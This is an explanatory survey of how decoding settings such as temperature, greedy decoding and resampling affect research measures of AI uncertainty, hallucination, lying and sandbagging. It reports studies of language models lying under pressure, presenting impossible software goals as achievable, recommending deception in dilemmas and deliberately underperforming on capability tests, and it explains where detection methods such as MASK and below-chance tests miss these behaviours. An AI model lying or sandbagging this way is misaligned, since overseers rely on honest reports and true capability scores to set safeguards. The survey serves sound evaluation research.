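All these scores assume that a model that knows the answer will keep giving it. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic tested this assumption in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), before semantic entropy existed. They drew 200 answers per question at T = 1 and estimated entropy by averaging −log P(A | Q), the negative log-probability of each whole answer A to question Q. On trivia, entropy was lower on average for questions the model got right.

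On HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, entropy became a worse guide as the models grew. The larger models solved harder problems but often wrote several different correct programs for the same problem. Kadavath and colleagues concluded that entropy was not a robust measure of whether a model knows an answer, especially for larger models.

Their measure treated every string of tokens as a separate answer, so "Washington" and "George Washington" would have counted as disagreement. Grouping answers by meaning fixes this, and for code a tester can group programs that behave alike. But grouping can't help when a question has several right answers. For example, one question in their prompts asks for a celebrated civil rights leader. A model that names a different suitable person each time has high semantic entropy even though there is no gap in its knowledge.

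The same study shows how temperature can affect whether a model is judged overconfident. A model is calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the answers to which it assigns a 70% probability are right. Models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards responses people prefer, at first looked badly calibrated. A simple change of temperature made them fairly well calibrated on several tests, so their probabilities still contained much of the information needed to correct their confidence.

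### How much does the temperature matter in practice?

Researchers agree that very low temperatures are a problem for methods that rely on sampling. *Generating with Confidence* (2023) describes its measures as unlikely to work at such temperatures, and reports that uncertainty was already harder to estimate at T = 0.5.

Cecere, Bacciu and colleagues (2025), in *Monte Carlo Temperature*, concluded that temperature fundamentally affects the quality of uncertainty estimates. The best value depends on the model and the dataset, and finding it takes many trial runs. Their method instead varies the temperature across samples. It did about as well as the best fixed temperature, with no statistically significant difference. This suggests that testers can avoid the tuning, though temperature still matters because the method works by covering a range of values.

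More recent measurements are less dramatic. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) tested five temperatures from 0.3 to 1.2. At higher temperatures, there were generally fewer questions for which all the answers had the same meaning, but hallucination detection did not consistently improve. The extra variety only sometimes reflected real uncertainty.

*Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) samples five completions after each step in a chain of thought and checks whether entropy keeps moving in one direction. Solutions that passed this check were more accurate than the rest by 23.1 percentage points at T = 0.3, 16.6 at 0.5, 21.9 at 0.7 and 14.4 at 1.0. The gap was widest at the lowest temperature and did not follow a steady trend, although according to the paper low temperatures understate uncertainty and high ones add noise. With 300 problems per setting, each gap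 has a standard error of about six points, so the differences between these gaps could easily be due to chance.

*Mind the Gap* (Testoni and Calixto, 2025) provides the clearest evidence that temperature may not matter. It tested ten open models on 1,810 clinical questions, sampling ten responses per question from each model and computing the entropy of its choices among four options. Raising the temperature from 0.6 to 1.0 had little effect on how the models ranked for accuracy or on how well entropy separated right from wrong answers.

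Two features of the test may have limited the effect. Each question could produce at most four groups, and the researchers shuffled the options before each sample, so some of the variation came from the prompt rather than from decoding.

The exception was DeepSeek-R1-70B, a reasoning model, which became less accurate and less well calibrated at the higher temperature. At T = 1, its entropy scores separated right from wrong answers better than any other model's (AUROC 0.898), which made them the best for choosing which answers to check first. But its calibration error was the largest of the ten models (0.119), so its scores were the least reliable as probabilities. The decline might be because temperature affects more sampling steps in a long chain of thought, but s1.1-32B, another reasoning model in the study, followed the general pattern.

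Uncertainty scores can also change when decoding involves no randomness. Hashimoto, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2025), in *Decoding Uncertainty*, compared nine deterministic decoding methods on question answering, summarisation, translation and code. They discarded the most uncertain outputs first and measured how much this improved the quality of the rest, on a scale where 100 means a perfect ordering.

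Contrastive search, which penalises repetition, beat greedy decoding by only 0.4 to 1.3 points on average for Llama3-8B and Zephyr-7B. Beam search, which keeps several partial outputs and extends the most probable ones, did much worse than greedy decoding on Llama3-8B. It scored 14.0 against 23.6 when the uncertainty score was the probability of the whole output, and 4.2 against 22.4 when it was the average entropy per token. A tester who switches to beam search could therefore wrongly conclude that the model's confidence is uninformative.

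### Confident errors despite knowledge

Even a perfect uncertainty score would miss errors that the model makes with confidence. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) looked for such errors on questions the models could answer. As in *HACK*, they took questions that a model had answered correctly six times out of six and changed the surrounding text, for example by adding a child's request for help with a school project. They kept the cases where the greedy answer became wrong and measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between that probability and the next most likely token's, and semantic entropy.

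The cut-off for each measure was the one that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the errors were still classed as certain. Instruction tuning made confidence less informative. About 20% of Mistral-7B's errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5 in the base version and at least 0.9 in the instruction-tuned version.

To test whether the cut-off had let these errors through by chance, the researchers compared the confident errors under the child's request with those under a different prompt, a conversation between two students. For Mistral on TriviaQA, with confidence measured by first-token probability, 28% of the questions that produced a confident error under either prompt did so under both. Random sets of errors of the same size overlapped by only 5%, so chance alone is a poor explanation.

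Resampling at the changed prompt would not expose this kind of error. If the wrong answer has a probability of 0.97 there, about 29 of 30 samples will contain it, just as with Caerleon. The tester would record a stable false belief, and only a second prompt could reveal that the model answers correctly without the added text. "Consistently incorrect" therefore describes a model's answers to one prompt, and calling that pattern a belief assumes that the answer would stay the same if the wording changed.

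In *HACK*, Simhi and colleagues repeated the semantic entropy measurement for the Mistral models at two temperatures and found even more errors with high certainty at T = 0.5 than at T = 1. They took this as further proof that such errors do not depend on temperature. But a lower temperature makes most answers look more certain, so the increase supports their claim less than it seems to, and the result at T = 1 is stronger evidence.

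### Does decoding change how often a model hallucinates?

In the comparison by Orgad and colleagues, neither greedy decoding nor random sampling consistently produced more false answers. If every error counts as a hallucination, as in their definition, the base version of Mistral-7B hallucinated on 37% of TriviaQA questions with greedy decoding and 46% with a random sample at T = 1. On mathematics problems, the rates were 75% with greedy decoding and 64% with a random sample. For the instruction-tuned version, the two methods differed by no more than three percentage points on either set.

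Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues (2025) made a broader comparison in *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, covering 37 models with up to 70 billion parameters. They generated answers to TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, and replies in FaithDial, where a model must stick to a supplied text. Greedy decoding and beam search led to less hallucination than three kinds of sampling. Their significance tests show that decoding made a difference but don't measure how large it was.

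The result also depends on how a tester detects hallucinations. On TruthfulQA, decoding had no significant effect on one automatic measure of factual consistency (p = 0.207), but it had a significant effect on the others. That one measure agreed with human labels no better than chance, and it labelled every response in two sets of dialogues a hallucination. GPT-4 as a judge agreed best with human labels on average, but it scored only 0.74, where chance would give 0.50 to 0.56.

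### Decoding methods that promise more truth

Some researchers have designed decoding methods to make answers more truthful. DoLa compares the logits from a model's early and late layers and favours tokens whose scores rise in the later ones. Inference-time intervention uses a probe to find a direction associated with truth, then shifts the model's activations in that direction. Other researchers train an adapter, a small network that adjusts the logits. On TruthfulQA, DoLa raised the original LLaMA-7B's score by 12 points, and inference-time intervention raised the score of Alpaca, an early instruction-tuned model, by 32.6 points.

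Sun (2026), in *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, re-examined 15 methods on newer models that start from much higher scores. Under ordinary test conditions, an adapter for Llama-3-8B-Instruct appeared to raise the share of answers that were both truthful and informative by 7.5 points. Under stricter conditions, the result was a loss of 2.0 points compared with greedy decoding. Sun identifies five features of the evaluation that can produce such discrepancies:

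- Training and test questions may overlap. The 7.5-point gain came from an adapter trained partly on TruthfulQA questions. Training on a different dataset reduced it to 1.0.
- Judges disagree. On the same 100 questions, one judge model put the adapter 1 point ahead of greedy decoding with its default prompt and 3 points behind with a detailed rubric. A second judge model put it 21 points behind.
- Studies may leave out simple alternatives. Merely setting the temperature to 0.3 gained 2.0 points on those questions, more than any of the token-level truthfulness methods.
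- A method may change the style of the answers. The adapter's 1.0-point gain halved when Sun compared answers of similar length, and became a 2.2-point loss when refusals were left out.
- Small differences may be noise. Scores varied by about 1.3 points between random seeds, and the adapter's small gain on 100 questions became the 2.0-point loss on all 817.

The 95% confidence interval for the loss runs from −4.9 to +1.1 points, which includes zero, so the reversal does not show that the adapter does harm. It also does not show that T = 0.3 is a better setting, since its gain on the full set was 1.0 point, with an interval from −1.6 to +3.5.

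Sun's account is also incomplete because overlap alone cannot explain the original gain. In a separate experiment, an adapter trained with about the same overlap, 27%, scored 1.5 points below greedy decoding. The better-supported conclusion is that the judge, the question sample and the style of the answers can each affect the results more than the decoding method being tested.

Contrastive decoding, which subtracts a weaker model's logits, can make a model look more truthful by making it say less. As Sun increased the method's strength, the share of truthful answers rose from 84% to 93%, but the share of informative answers fell from 76% to 42%. Counting only false statements would have shown the improvement but not the loss of information.

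Asking for a chain of thought helped much more than changing how the model picked tokens. It raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 61.1% to 73.0% on TruthfulQA and from 75.6% to 81.2% on TriviaQA. A version that asked for brief reasoning and a short answer scored 75.0%, so longer answers were not the reason for the gain. The benefit still depends on the model and the test. A chain of thought raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score by 16.0 points on TriviaQA but lowered it by 0.6 points on TruthfulQA.

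### Hallucination rates at different effort levels

Published comparisons of current reasoning models usually name an effort level. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, uses its AA-Omniscience test to calculate what it calls a hallucination rate, the share of questions on which a model guesses, out of all those it fails to answer correctly. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), the firm reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. In *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026), it reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

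Each figure describes a model at a particular setting. The large gaps between the figures are good evidence that these systems, as tested, differ in how readily they guess. They do not show that more effort causes more guessing, because the models differ in many other ways and one developer's "high" effort may not match another's. Testing that would require comparing the same model at several effort levels.

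Even then, the hallucination rate could mislead. Suppose a model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly, gives 30 false answers and declines the remaining 30. Its rate is 30 false answers out of the 60 questions it didn't answer correctly, or 50%. If more effort turns 20 of the refusals into right answers and the false answers stay the same, the rate becomes 30 out of 40, or 75%. The rate has risen even though the model is more accurate and gives no more false answers than before. A tester who compares effort levels should report the numbers of right answers, false answers and refusals alongside the rate. To find out whether the 30 false answers are guesses or stable errors, the tester would still have to ask those questions again.

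## Lying: telling a false statement from an unlucky sample

Calling a false answer a lie implies that the model believed a different answer when it gave this one. One output can't establish this, because a model that usually gives the right answer will sometimes sample a wrong one.

### What a charge of lying needs

A verdict that a model lied about some claim p rests on three premises, and stricter definitions add a fourth:

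1. The model asserted p.
2. The model believes that p is false.
3. The assertion was not an accident of sampling.
4. The model aimed to make someone believe p.

Suppose a model names Ottawa as the capital of Canada 97% of the time and Toronto 3% of the time. A tester asks once and gets Toronto, then asks three more times to find out what the model believes and gets Ottawa each time. The model has contradicted its own belief, but only because of random sampling. Across 1,000 such questions, this procedure would produce about 27 contradictions (0.03 × 0.97³ = 0.027) even with no pressure to lie. Greedy decoding would produce none. A tester can measure this background rate by asking the neutral question once more, and only contradictions in excess of that rate under pressure are evidence of lying.

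*Can LLMs Lie?* (Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025) defines hallucination and lying as probabilities. Hallucination is 1 − P(truth) when the model answers a plain question, and lying is 1 − P(truth | lying intent), where the prompt tells the model to lie or gives it a reason to. A model that ignored the instruction and made its usual errors would therefore have a lying rate equal to its hallucination rate. The difference between the two rates shows the effect of the instruction. For some experiments, Huan and colleagues estimate the probability from one sampled response per question, which works for an average over many questions but reveals little about any one of them.

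No decoding setting can show that a model is trying to mislead. Repeated sampling can show that the model makes a false statement mainly when it has something to gain from it, but that pattern could come from a habit of agreeing with the prompt as well as from an intent to mislead.

### How MASK reaches a verdict

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, tested 30 models on 1,500 examples designed to separate honesty from accuracy. Each example centres on a proposition with a value to fill in, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. The verdict takes five steps:

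1. A pressure prompt gives the model a reason to misstate the proposition, for example in a press statement.
2. A neutral prompt asks about the same proposition three times. If the proposition has a yes-or-no answer, two further questions probe related details.
3. A second language model, acting as judge, converts each answer into a value of the proposition. Non-committal answers get no value.
4. If the neutral answers disagree or show no knowledge, the example gets the label "no belief".
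5. A program compares the statement under pressure with the belief. If they differ, the example counts as a lie.

The honesty score is one minus the share of lies. Evasive answers and "no belief" cases never count as lies, but they stay in the total used to compute that share. One of the six types of scenario skips the belief questions because the prompt supplies the facts. Ren and colleagues wrote scenarios in which a false statement could plausibly deceive someone, but they don't test separately for an aim to mislead.

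The labels contain errors. The automatic procedure agreed with manual labels on 86.4% of a sample of 150 examples. Anthropic built a set of about 200,000 labelled examples of deception, partly from MASK scenarios. On review, it changed about a quarter of its labels and attributed this to the difficulty of telling deception from confusion.

Ren and colleagues specify how many times they ask each question, but not the temperature. The UK AI Security Institute's version, Inspect Evals' *MASK*, also defaults to one answer under pressure and three belief answers, and lets the user choose the temperature. Two testers could therefore publish MASK scores based on the same number of repeats but very different temperatures. At temperature zero, the three belief answers will normally be identical, so repeating the question checks almost nothing. The related questions still offer some protection, but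 only for yes-or-no propositions.

### How a lie turns into "no belief"

Suppose a model under pressure always makes the same false statement. When asked neutrally at T = 1, it gives the true answer with probability 0.8 and the false one with probability 0.2. The tester changes only the temperature of the belief questions and requires all three answers to match. For simplicity, the tester asks no related questions.

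| Temperature of the belief questions | Lie | No belief | Honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 83.4% | 16.6% | 0.0% |
| 1 | 51.2% | 48.0% | 0.8% |
| 2 | 29.6% | 66.7% | 3.7% |

At T = 1, the chance of three true answers is 0.8³, or 51.2%. The measured lying rate falls from 100% to about 30% as the temperature rises, and the honesty score climbs from 0 to about 70%, although the model's behaviour under pressure never changes. The "honest" cases are those in which all three belief answers happen to be false, so the false statement appears to match a belief. Asking more often also lowers the lying rate, which at T = 1 would be 33% with five belief answers and 11% with ten.

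Greedy belief answers can produce the opposite mistake. Suppose a model has no information about whether a proposition is true and gives either answer with almost equal probability, under pressure or not. At T = 1, its three belief answers agree 25% of the time, and its statement under pressure then contradicts them half the time, so the tester records a lie in 12.5% of cases. If the tester uses greedy decoding for the belief questions only, the three answers always agree. The tester then mistakes a guess for a belief and records a lie whenever the statement under pressure differs from it, which happens in 50% of cases.

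The share of "no belief" labels therefore needs to appear next to any honesty score, especially when a researcher claims an improvement. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that three ways of shifting a model's activations raised the MASK honesty of Llama-3.3-70B from 53.6% to between 75.5% and 81.2%, with one run of each pressure prompt. Gains this large may well be real, but steering could also raise the score by making the model's belief answers less consistent, without making any statement more truthful.

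### One run or ten

For most models, Ren and colleagues also ran each pressure prompt ten times and counted an example as a lie if any of the ten answers was a lie.

| Model | Lies in one run | Lies in at least one of ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 2 | 63.0% | 71.2% |
| GPT-4o | 44.5% | 63.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.6% | 42.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.5% | 46.7% |

Llama-3.1-8B lies less often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet by the first measure and more often by the second, so a buyer who wants the more honest model would choose differently depending on the measure.

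The gap between the columns also gives a minimum for the share of examples on which a single run's verdict depends on the draw. An example on which GPT-4o lies in all ten runs adds equally to both columns. If the single run was typical of the ten, an example with one to nine lies adds a full count to the second column and, on average, at least a tenth of a count to the first, so it widens the gap by at most 0.9 of a count. A gap of 18.5 percentage points therefore means that GPT-4o lied in some runs but not others on at least 20% of the examples.

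However, most of GPT-4o's lies cluster in particular examples rather than occurring as random slips. If every example had the same 44.5% chance of a lie, ten runs would have produced at least one on 99.7% of them. The actual figure is 63.0%, partly because examples without a belief can never count as lies, but mainly because of this clustering.

In a LessWrong discussion of *The MASK Benchmark*, a reader objected that the ten-run score does not distinguish infrequent from frequent lying. This criticism is fair, because a model that lies once in ten runs gets the same verdict as one that lies every time. The ten-run score is useful for testing whether a model will ever lie under a given prompt, while the average is useful for measuring how often it lies. Reporting the number of lies out of ten for each example would show both.

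The choice affects one of the study's main conclusions. Models trained with more computing power had lower honesty scores, with a rank correlation of −0.60. But small models give inconsistent belief answers more often, which makes them less likely to be counted as lying. When Ren and colleagues left out the examples without a belief, the correlation weakened. When they also used ten runs instead of one, it disappeared. The evidence that larger models are not more honest still holds, but the stronger claim that they are less honest depends on the protocol.

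### Deceptive answers that flip

*Think Before You Lie* (Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) studies how resampling affects deceptive answers. Models were given dilemmas in which honesty has a downside. In one, a manager praises an employee for a colleague's analysis, and the employee would lose a raise by correcting the mistake. The model reasons about the dilemma and then recommends either the honest or the deceptive option.

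For each dilemma, Yuan and colleagues drew five reasoning traces at T = 1 and checked whether the four later recommendations matched the first. A large proportion of the initially deceptive recommendations became honest on resampling, while honest ones seldom changed. The pattern held across open models from the Gemma, Qwen and Olmo families, two sets of dilemmas and several lengths of reasoning. They report the flip rates only in charts.

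Their explanation is that deception is metastable, meaning it persists until a small disturbance dislodges it. They picture the model's possible internal states as a space in which honest answers occupy large, connected regions and deceptive answers occupy small islands. Reasoning moves the model through this space, so the model is more likely to leave a deceptive island than a large honest region. This would also explain why reasoning made the models more honest.

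The difference in flip rates is weaker evidence for this account than it looks. Suppose 200 of 1,000 dilemmas get deceptive first answers and 800 get honest ones, roughly the split the study found when models answered without reasoning. A second round of samples should have about the same split, because only the random draw has changed. About as many dilemmas must therefore move from deceptive to honest as move the other way. If 100 move in each direction, half of the deceptive answers flip but only an eighth of the honest ones do, and this four-to-one ratio stays the same however many move. The rarer answer will always have the higher flip rate, whatever the model's internal states are.

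The total number of flips is more informative. If the model had a settled preference for deception in 200 dilemmas and for honesty in the other 800, no recommendations would flip. Yuan and colleagues found many flips, which shows that when the model recommends deception, it could often just as easily have recommended honesty.

Other experiments in the study test the metastability account more directly. The researchers took the internal states at the end of two traces that led to the same recommendation, moved step by step from one state to the other, and checked whether the recommendation's probability stayed above 0.5. For Olmo-3-7B, it stayed above 0.5 on every path between honest states and on 49.7% of paths between deceptive ones. For Gemma-3-12B, the figures were 100% and 83.9%. Qwen-3-4B and Gemma-3-4B showed no difference until the researchers added noise, and the difference was then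 mostly small. The islands may therefore exist in only some models.

Deceptive answers were hard to predict from the reasoning that preceded them. A second model read traces from Gemma-3-27B, cut off just before they revealed the decision, and predicted the recommendation. Its predictions were about 97% accurate when the recommendation was honest but only about 53% accurate, hardly better than chance, when it was deceptive. Gemma still assigned its final recommendations a probability above 0.9, much as the three-branch model looks confident once it has chosen B.

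The study shows that when models give advice in fixed dilemmas, their deceptive recommendations are unstable under resampling. A model that recommends accepting undeserved praise, though, has not asserted anything it believes to be false, and people, not the model, labelled the options as honest or deceptive. Lies of the kind MASK looks for may also be unstable, as the ten-run results suggest for some examples, but the dilemmas can't establish this.

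### A stable average and unstable verdicts

*Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (Wu, Du and colleagues, August 2025) seems to point the other way. The study looked for deception in response to ordinary prompts, using puzzles about who can contact whom. The model reads a list of facts (for example, Lucy Young can contact Brenda Torres) and says whether the first person in a chain can reach the last. In some puzzles, one link is missing, so the right answer is no. The model then gets a shorter question that depends on the same missing link.

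Wu and colleagues count a wrong answer to the long question followed by a right answer to the short one as deceptive behaviour, because they assume the easier question reveals the model's belief. With ten people in the chain, the score was 0.269 for GPT-4.1 and 0.617 for GPT-4.1-mini. A model that flipped a fair coin for both answers would score 0.25, so deception cannot be distinguished from guessing by this score alone. They therefore add a second score, which measures whether the model does better on complete chains than on broken ones, or the reverse, and would be zero for a model that flipped coins. They treat high values on both scores as strong evidence of deception.

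They then varied the temperature from 0 to 1 for OpenAI models, again with ten people in the chain, and both scores stayed largely the same. They ran their main experiments at a temperature of 1, partly because some OpenAI reasoning models accept no other value.

The two findings are compatible because one concerns the overall rate of deception and the other concerns verdicts on individual questions. In the example with 1,000 dilemmas, the rate of deception is 20% in both rounds, yet 200 individual verdicts change. The overall rate can also stay the same when the temperature changes. Suppose that at T = 1 a model answers deceptively with probability 0.3 on half of the questions and 0.7 on the other half, for an average of 50%. Under greedy decoding, it always answers the first half honestly and the second half deceptively, so the average is still 50%. But two runs at T = 1 would disagree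 on 42% of the questions, while two greedy runs would agree on all of them.

This balance is not guaranteed. If every question had a 0.3 chance of a deceptive answer, greedy decoding would reduce the rate from 30% to zero. The stable scores suggest that the OpenAI models either answered most puzzles the same way nearly every time or leaned in different directions on different puzzles, so that the effects roughly cancelled out.

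The tests also differ in output length, which could matter. Wu and colleagues asked for a single word, while the full traces from Gemma-3-27B averaged more than 1,200 words. The puzzle scores also may not measure lying. A model that handles short chains but loses track of long ones will look inconsistent, and if it also tends to assume that chains are complete, it will score high on both measures without any aim to mislead. The study is good evidence that this pattern of answers does not depend much on temperature, at least for short answers from the models it tested.

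### Different settings in one comparison

Models are harder to compare when they run at different settings. In *SWE-DeceptionBench*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on 720 software engineering requests and collected one response to each. They set the temperature to zero where a provider's interface allowed it and used the provider's defaults otherwise.

Half of the requests contain demands that cannot all be met, such as proof from a few tests that a program has no defects. A response counts as deceptive if the model recognises the problem in its written reasoning but presents the goal as achievable. If it never notices the problem, the response counts as a hallucination or a capability failure. This puts the evidence for belief and the assertion in the same output, so the two can't differ merely because they came from separate draws, as they can in MASK. (In the other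 half, the user asks for help in deceiving someone else, which tests willingness to assist more than lying.)

Without added rewards or pressure, the deception rate on the impossible requests ranged from 2.5% for GPT-5.5 to 90.8% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. A difference in temperature seems unlikely to explain a gap that large. But GPT-5.5 gave three deceptive responses out of 120 and Claude Opus 4.8 gave four (3.3%), so a new set of responses could reverse their order.

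Comparisons within a model are safer because its settings stay the same. When the prompt added pressure, such as a threat of negative consequences, GPT-5.5's rate rose from 2.5% to 55.0%. An occasional unlucky sample could not produce a rise that large. Liu and colleagues describe only the observable behaviour and don't infer intent from any of these responses, which is sensible for a test with one response per request.

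### When the truth is the rare sample

Models trained to censor political topics may give false answers more often than true ones. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) studied two Qwen3 models that often refuse, deflect or state falsehoods about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests, but sometimes answer truthfully. They drew ten responses at T = 1 to each of 90 questions and compared the responses with a list of more than 1,500 facts.

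One of their measures pools the ten responses. A fact counts as mentioned if the model states it correctly more often than it contradicts it, and as a lie if contradictions are more common. A single contradiction therefore doesn't count as a lie if the model usually states the fact correctly. But if one response contradicts the fact and the other nine leave it out, it still counts as a lie, so the measure gives little protection against an unlucky sample on facts the model rarely addresses.

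The occasional true answers are unlikely to be lucky guesses. Training the smaller model on general honesty examples, with nothing about the censored topics, raised the share of facts it revealed across ten responses from 26% to 73%, so it must have learned these facts before this training. The frequency of true answers in the original responses is less informative, because the researchers chose questions that got a mix of true and false answers over questions that the models always refused.

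MASK's belief test would work poorly on these models, because its neutral question triggers the falsehood. At T = 1, the tester would label a mixture of true and false answers "no belief". With greedy decoding, the model would probably give its usual false answer three times, and the tester would record that as its belief. If the model then repeated the falsehood under pressure, it would count as honest, although Casademunt and colleagues treat the same behaviour as suppression of knowledge.

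A tester can also ask the model to judge the false answer. In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) had models rate how likely their answers were to be true and, separately, how firmly they could defend them. The models often rated deceptive answers higher for defensibility than for truth. The truth ratings stayed low when the same model saw only the question and the answer, without the instructions that had produced it. Low truth ratings separated deceptive responses from others with an AUROC of up to 0.99 when the prompt asked for a falsehood and up to 0.89 when it did not. They worked less well for some models that other researchers had trained to answer falsely whenever a trigger appeared, because those models rated their false answers as likely to be true.

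This method avoids the neutral question, but it tests only whether the model believes the answer. The model that usually names Ottawa would give "Toronto" a low rating whether it had lied or drawn an unlucky token. To tell the two apart, the tester still has to rerun the original prompt and see how often the model answers "Toronto".

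## Sandbagging: telling unwilling from unable

A model sandbags when it deliberately does worse on a test than it could. Developers and governments use tests of dangerous abilities to decide how many safeguards a model needs, so a low score is reassuring only if the model did as well as it could.

Low scores have other causes too. The model may be incompetent, so it lacks the ability. It may refuse, which a tester can normally see in the text. Or the elicitation may be weak, so the tester's prompt, tools or settings fail to bring out an ability the model has. Anthropic's *sabotage evaluations* similarly distinguish a model that doesn't show its full capabilities because of safety training or an unclear question from one that shows them selectively, which is the main concern. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (Tice, Kreer and colleagues, 2024) counts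 underperformance as strategic if either the developer or the model caused it.

An unsuitable decoding protocol is a form of weak elicitation. With greedy decoding, the three-branch model always fails a question that it would almost certainly answer correctly at least once in ten samples, and the failure is not deliberate.

### From a gap in scores to a verdict

Most tests compare a plain condition with one that gives the model a reason, or an instruction, to do badly. A verdict of sandbagging then depends on four claims:

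1. The model scores lower in one condition than in the other.
2. The gap is larger than random variation would explain.
3. The decoding protocol did not produce the gap.
4. The model underperforms on purpose.

Both conditions need the same decoding settings, but shared settings can still hide or exaggerate the difference in accuracy between them. Suppose each question has two possible answers, and the model gives the right one with probability 0.9 in the plain condition. If a reason to do badly lowers this to 0.55, accuracy at T = 1 falls from 90% to 55%, but greedy decoding still picks the right answer every time, so a tester who uses only greedy decoding would see no sandbagging. If the probability falls to 0.45 instead, accuracy at T = 1 falls to 45%, but the greedy score drops from 100% to zero.

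The way a tester selects questions can also create a gap. *Propensities Please* (2026) describes a test of whether models hold back when a prompt tells them that high scorers will lose capabilities. The test keeps only questions that the same model answered correctly in the plain condition, and leaves out runs with no submitted answer. This helps separate sandbagging from incompetence and refusal. But if the plain answers are single random samples, some will be correct by luck. A model with a 70% chance of answering each question correctly would get about 70% of the retained questions right on a second plain run. That looks like a 30-point drop from a perfect score, even though the model had no reason to underperform. Repeating the plain condition on the retained questions would reveal this drop.

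### Scoring worse than a guesser

Neuropsychologists have a similar problem with patients who may be faking memory loss. One of their methods is a multiple-choice test. Someone who remembers nothing should score near chance, so someone who scores far below it probably recognises the right answers and avoids them.

Suppose a model gets 12 of 100 four-option questions right. Guessing would get 25 right on average, with a standard deviation of 4.3, and a guesser would score 12 or lower about once in 1,000 tests. A score of 12 is therefore better evidence of knowledge than a score of 25.

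This calculation can go wrong if the model favours a letter. If it always answers D, and D is right for only 12 of the questions, it will score 12 without knowing anything. *Can We Make an LLM Dumber, or Is It Just Playing Dumb?* (Gan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) gives a general rule. If letter c is the right answer to a share p꜀ of the questions, and the model picks c a share q꜀ of the time whatever the question, its expected score is Σ p꜀q꜀. This cannot be lower than the share of the rarest letter in the answer key. A tester should compare the model's score with this floor but allow for chance variation, because the floor applies to the expected score.

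In Gan and colleagues' test of 250 questions, the floor was 23.7%. When a prompt told Claude Opus 5 to get about 20% right, it got 1.2%, or three questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro got the same score when told to aim for 30%. Tempting wrong answers can also make an honest but weak model score below chance, but both models scored about 97% without the instruction, so that can't be the explanation here. Gan and colleagues treat such a score as strong evidence that a model is avoiding right answers, but not as proof of intent.

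A score above chance doesn't rule out sandbagging. With a differently worded instruction, GPT-5.6's score fell from 96.8% to 32.0%, and its answers were spread fairly evenly over the four letters. The below-chance test would have missed this.

Decoding also affects the test. Suppose a model avoids right answers only partly, so that at T = 1 each question's right answer has probability 0.12 and the three wrong ones share the rest equally:

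| Temperature | Expected right answers out of 100 | Chance that a guesser scores as low |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0 | almost 0% |
| 0.5 | 5 | almost 0% |
| 1 | 12 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 18 | 6% |

With a 5% cut-off, a typical result at T = 1 would count as avoidance and one at T = 2 would not. Greedy decoding gives the clearest signal, but it exaggerates the avoidance, because a model that gave right answers a probability of 0.24 would also score zero, although it avoids them only slightly.

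### Drifting towards certain letters

In *Below-Chance Blindness*, Cacioli (2026) tried the below-chance test on three small models: Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3.5-mini. Each model answered 500 ten-option questions in each of four subjects, with greedy decoding. Cacioli prompted the models to underperform deliberately and to act like a much weaker model.

None of the 12 combinations of model and subject scored below the 10% expected from guessing, and the lowest score was 15.6%. Qwen and Phi mostly did not follow the instruction. But they could avoid right answers. When told to choose the least likely option, Qwen scored as low as 2.4% and Phi as low as 3.0%.

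Llama followed the instruction to do badly, but mainly by shifting its answers towards certain letters. It chose E 31.8% of the time and F 26.1%, whereas its honest answers were spread almost evenly. On physics questions whose right answer was E, the instruction raised its accuracy by 32.7 percentage points.

The options always appeared in their original order, so the content of the options at E and F might have attracted the model. Cacioli tested this in an April 2026 follow-up, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging*, by rotating the options a random number of places. With the original order, the instruction to underperform reduced Llama's accuracy from 38.0% to 21.7%, and the model chose E 51.2% of the time. With the rotated order, it chose E 49.9% of the time, even though every option had moved.

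After the rotation, accuracy was 72.1% when the right answer was at E and 4.3% when it was at A. If Llama had ignored the content, it would have chosen E about half the time whether or not E was right. The 72.1% accuracy at E therefore suggests that Llama still favored right answers rather than avoiding them.

However, Llama gave the same letter before and after the rotation on only 37.3% of questions, below the 50% threshold Cacioli had set in advance for confirming that the model followed position. Its preference for E was a tendency across the whole test, so a tester could not have established it from one answer or from the accuracy score.

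### What a single score hides

Two models with similar scores can fail in different ways. Gan and colleagues adjusted Qwen3.5-4B to score about as well as a naturally weaker model from the same family (roughly 75% and 73%). The adjusted model chose its most common answer letter 46% of the time, compared with 28% for the weaker model. It also solved 41% of the hardest questions, while the weaker model solved 15%.

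Another approach is to look for improbable combinations of successes and failures. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, collected one response per question at temperature zero and flagged models that failed easy questions while passing hard ones. The test used harmful requests, and sandbagging meant being unusually cautious because of the evaluation. The method caught at least 80% of cases where a prompt changed a model's behaviour on only some questions, at a threshold that also flagged 10% of ordinary models. It missed most cases where the prompt changed behaviour on every question.

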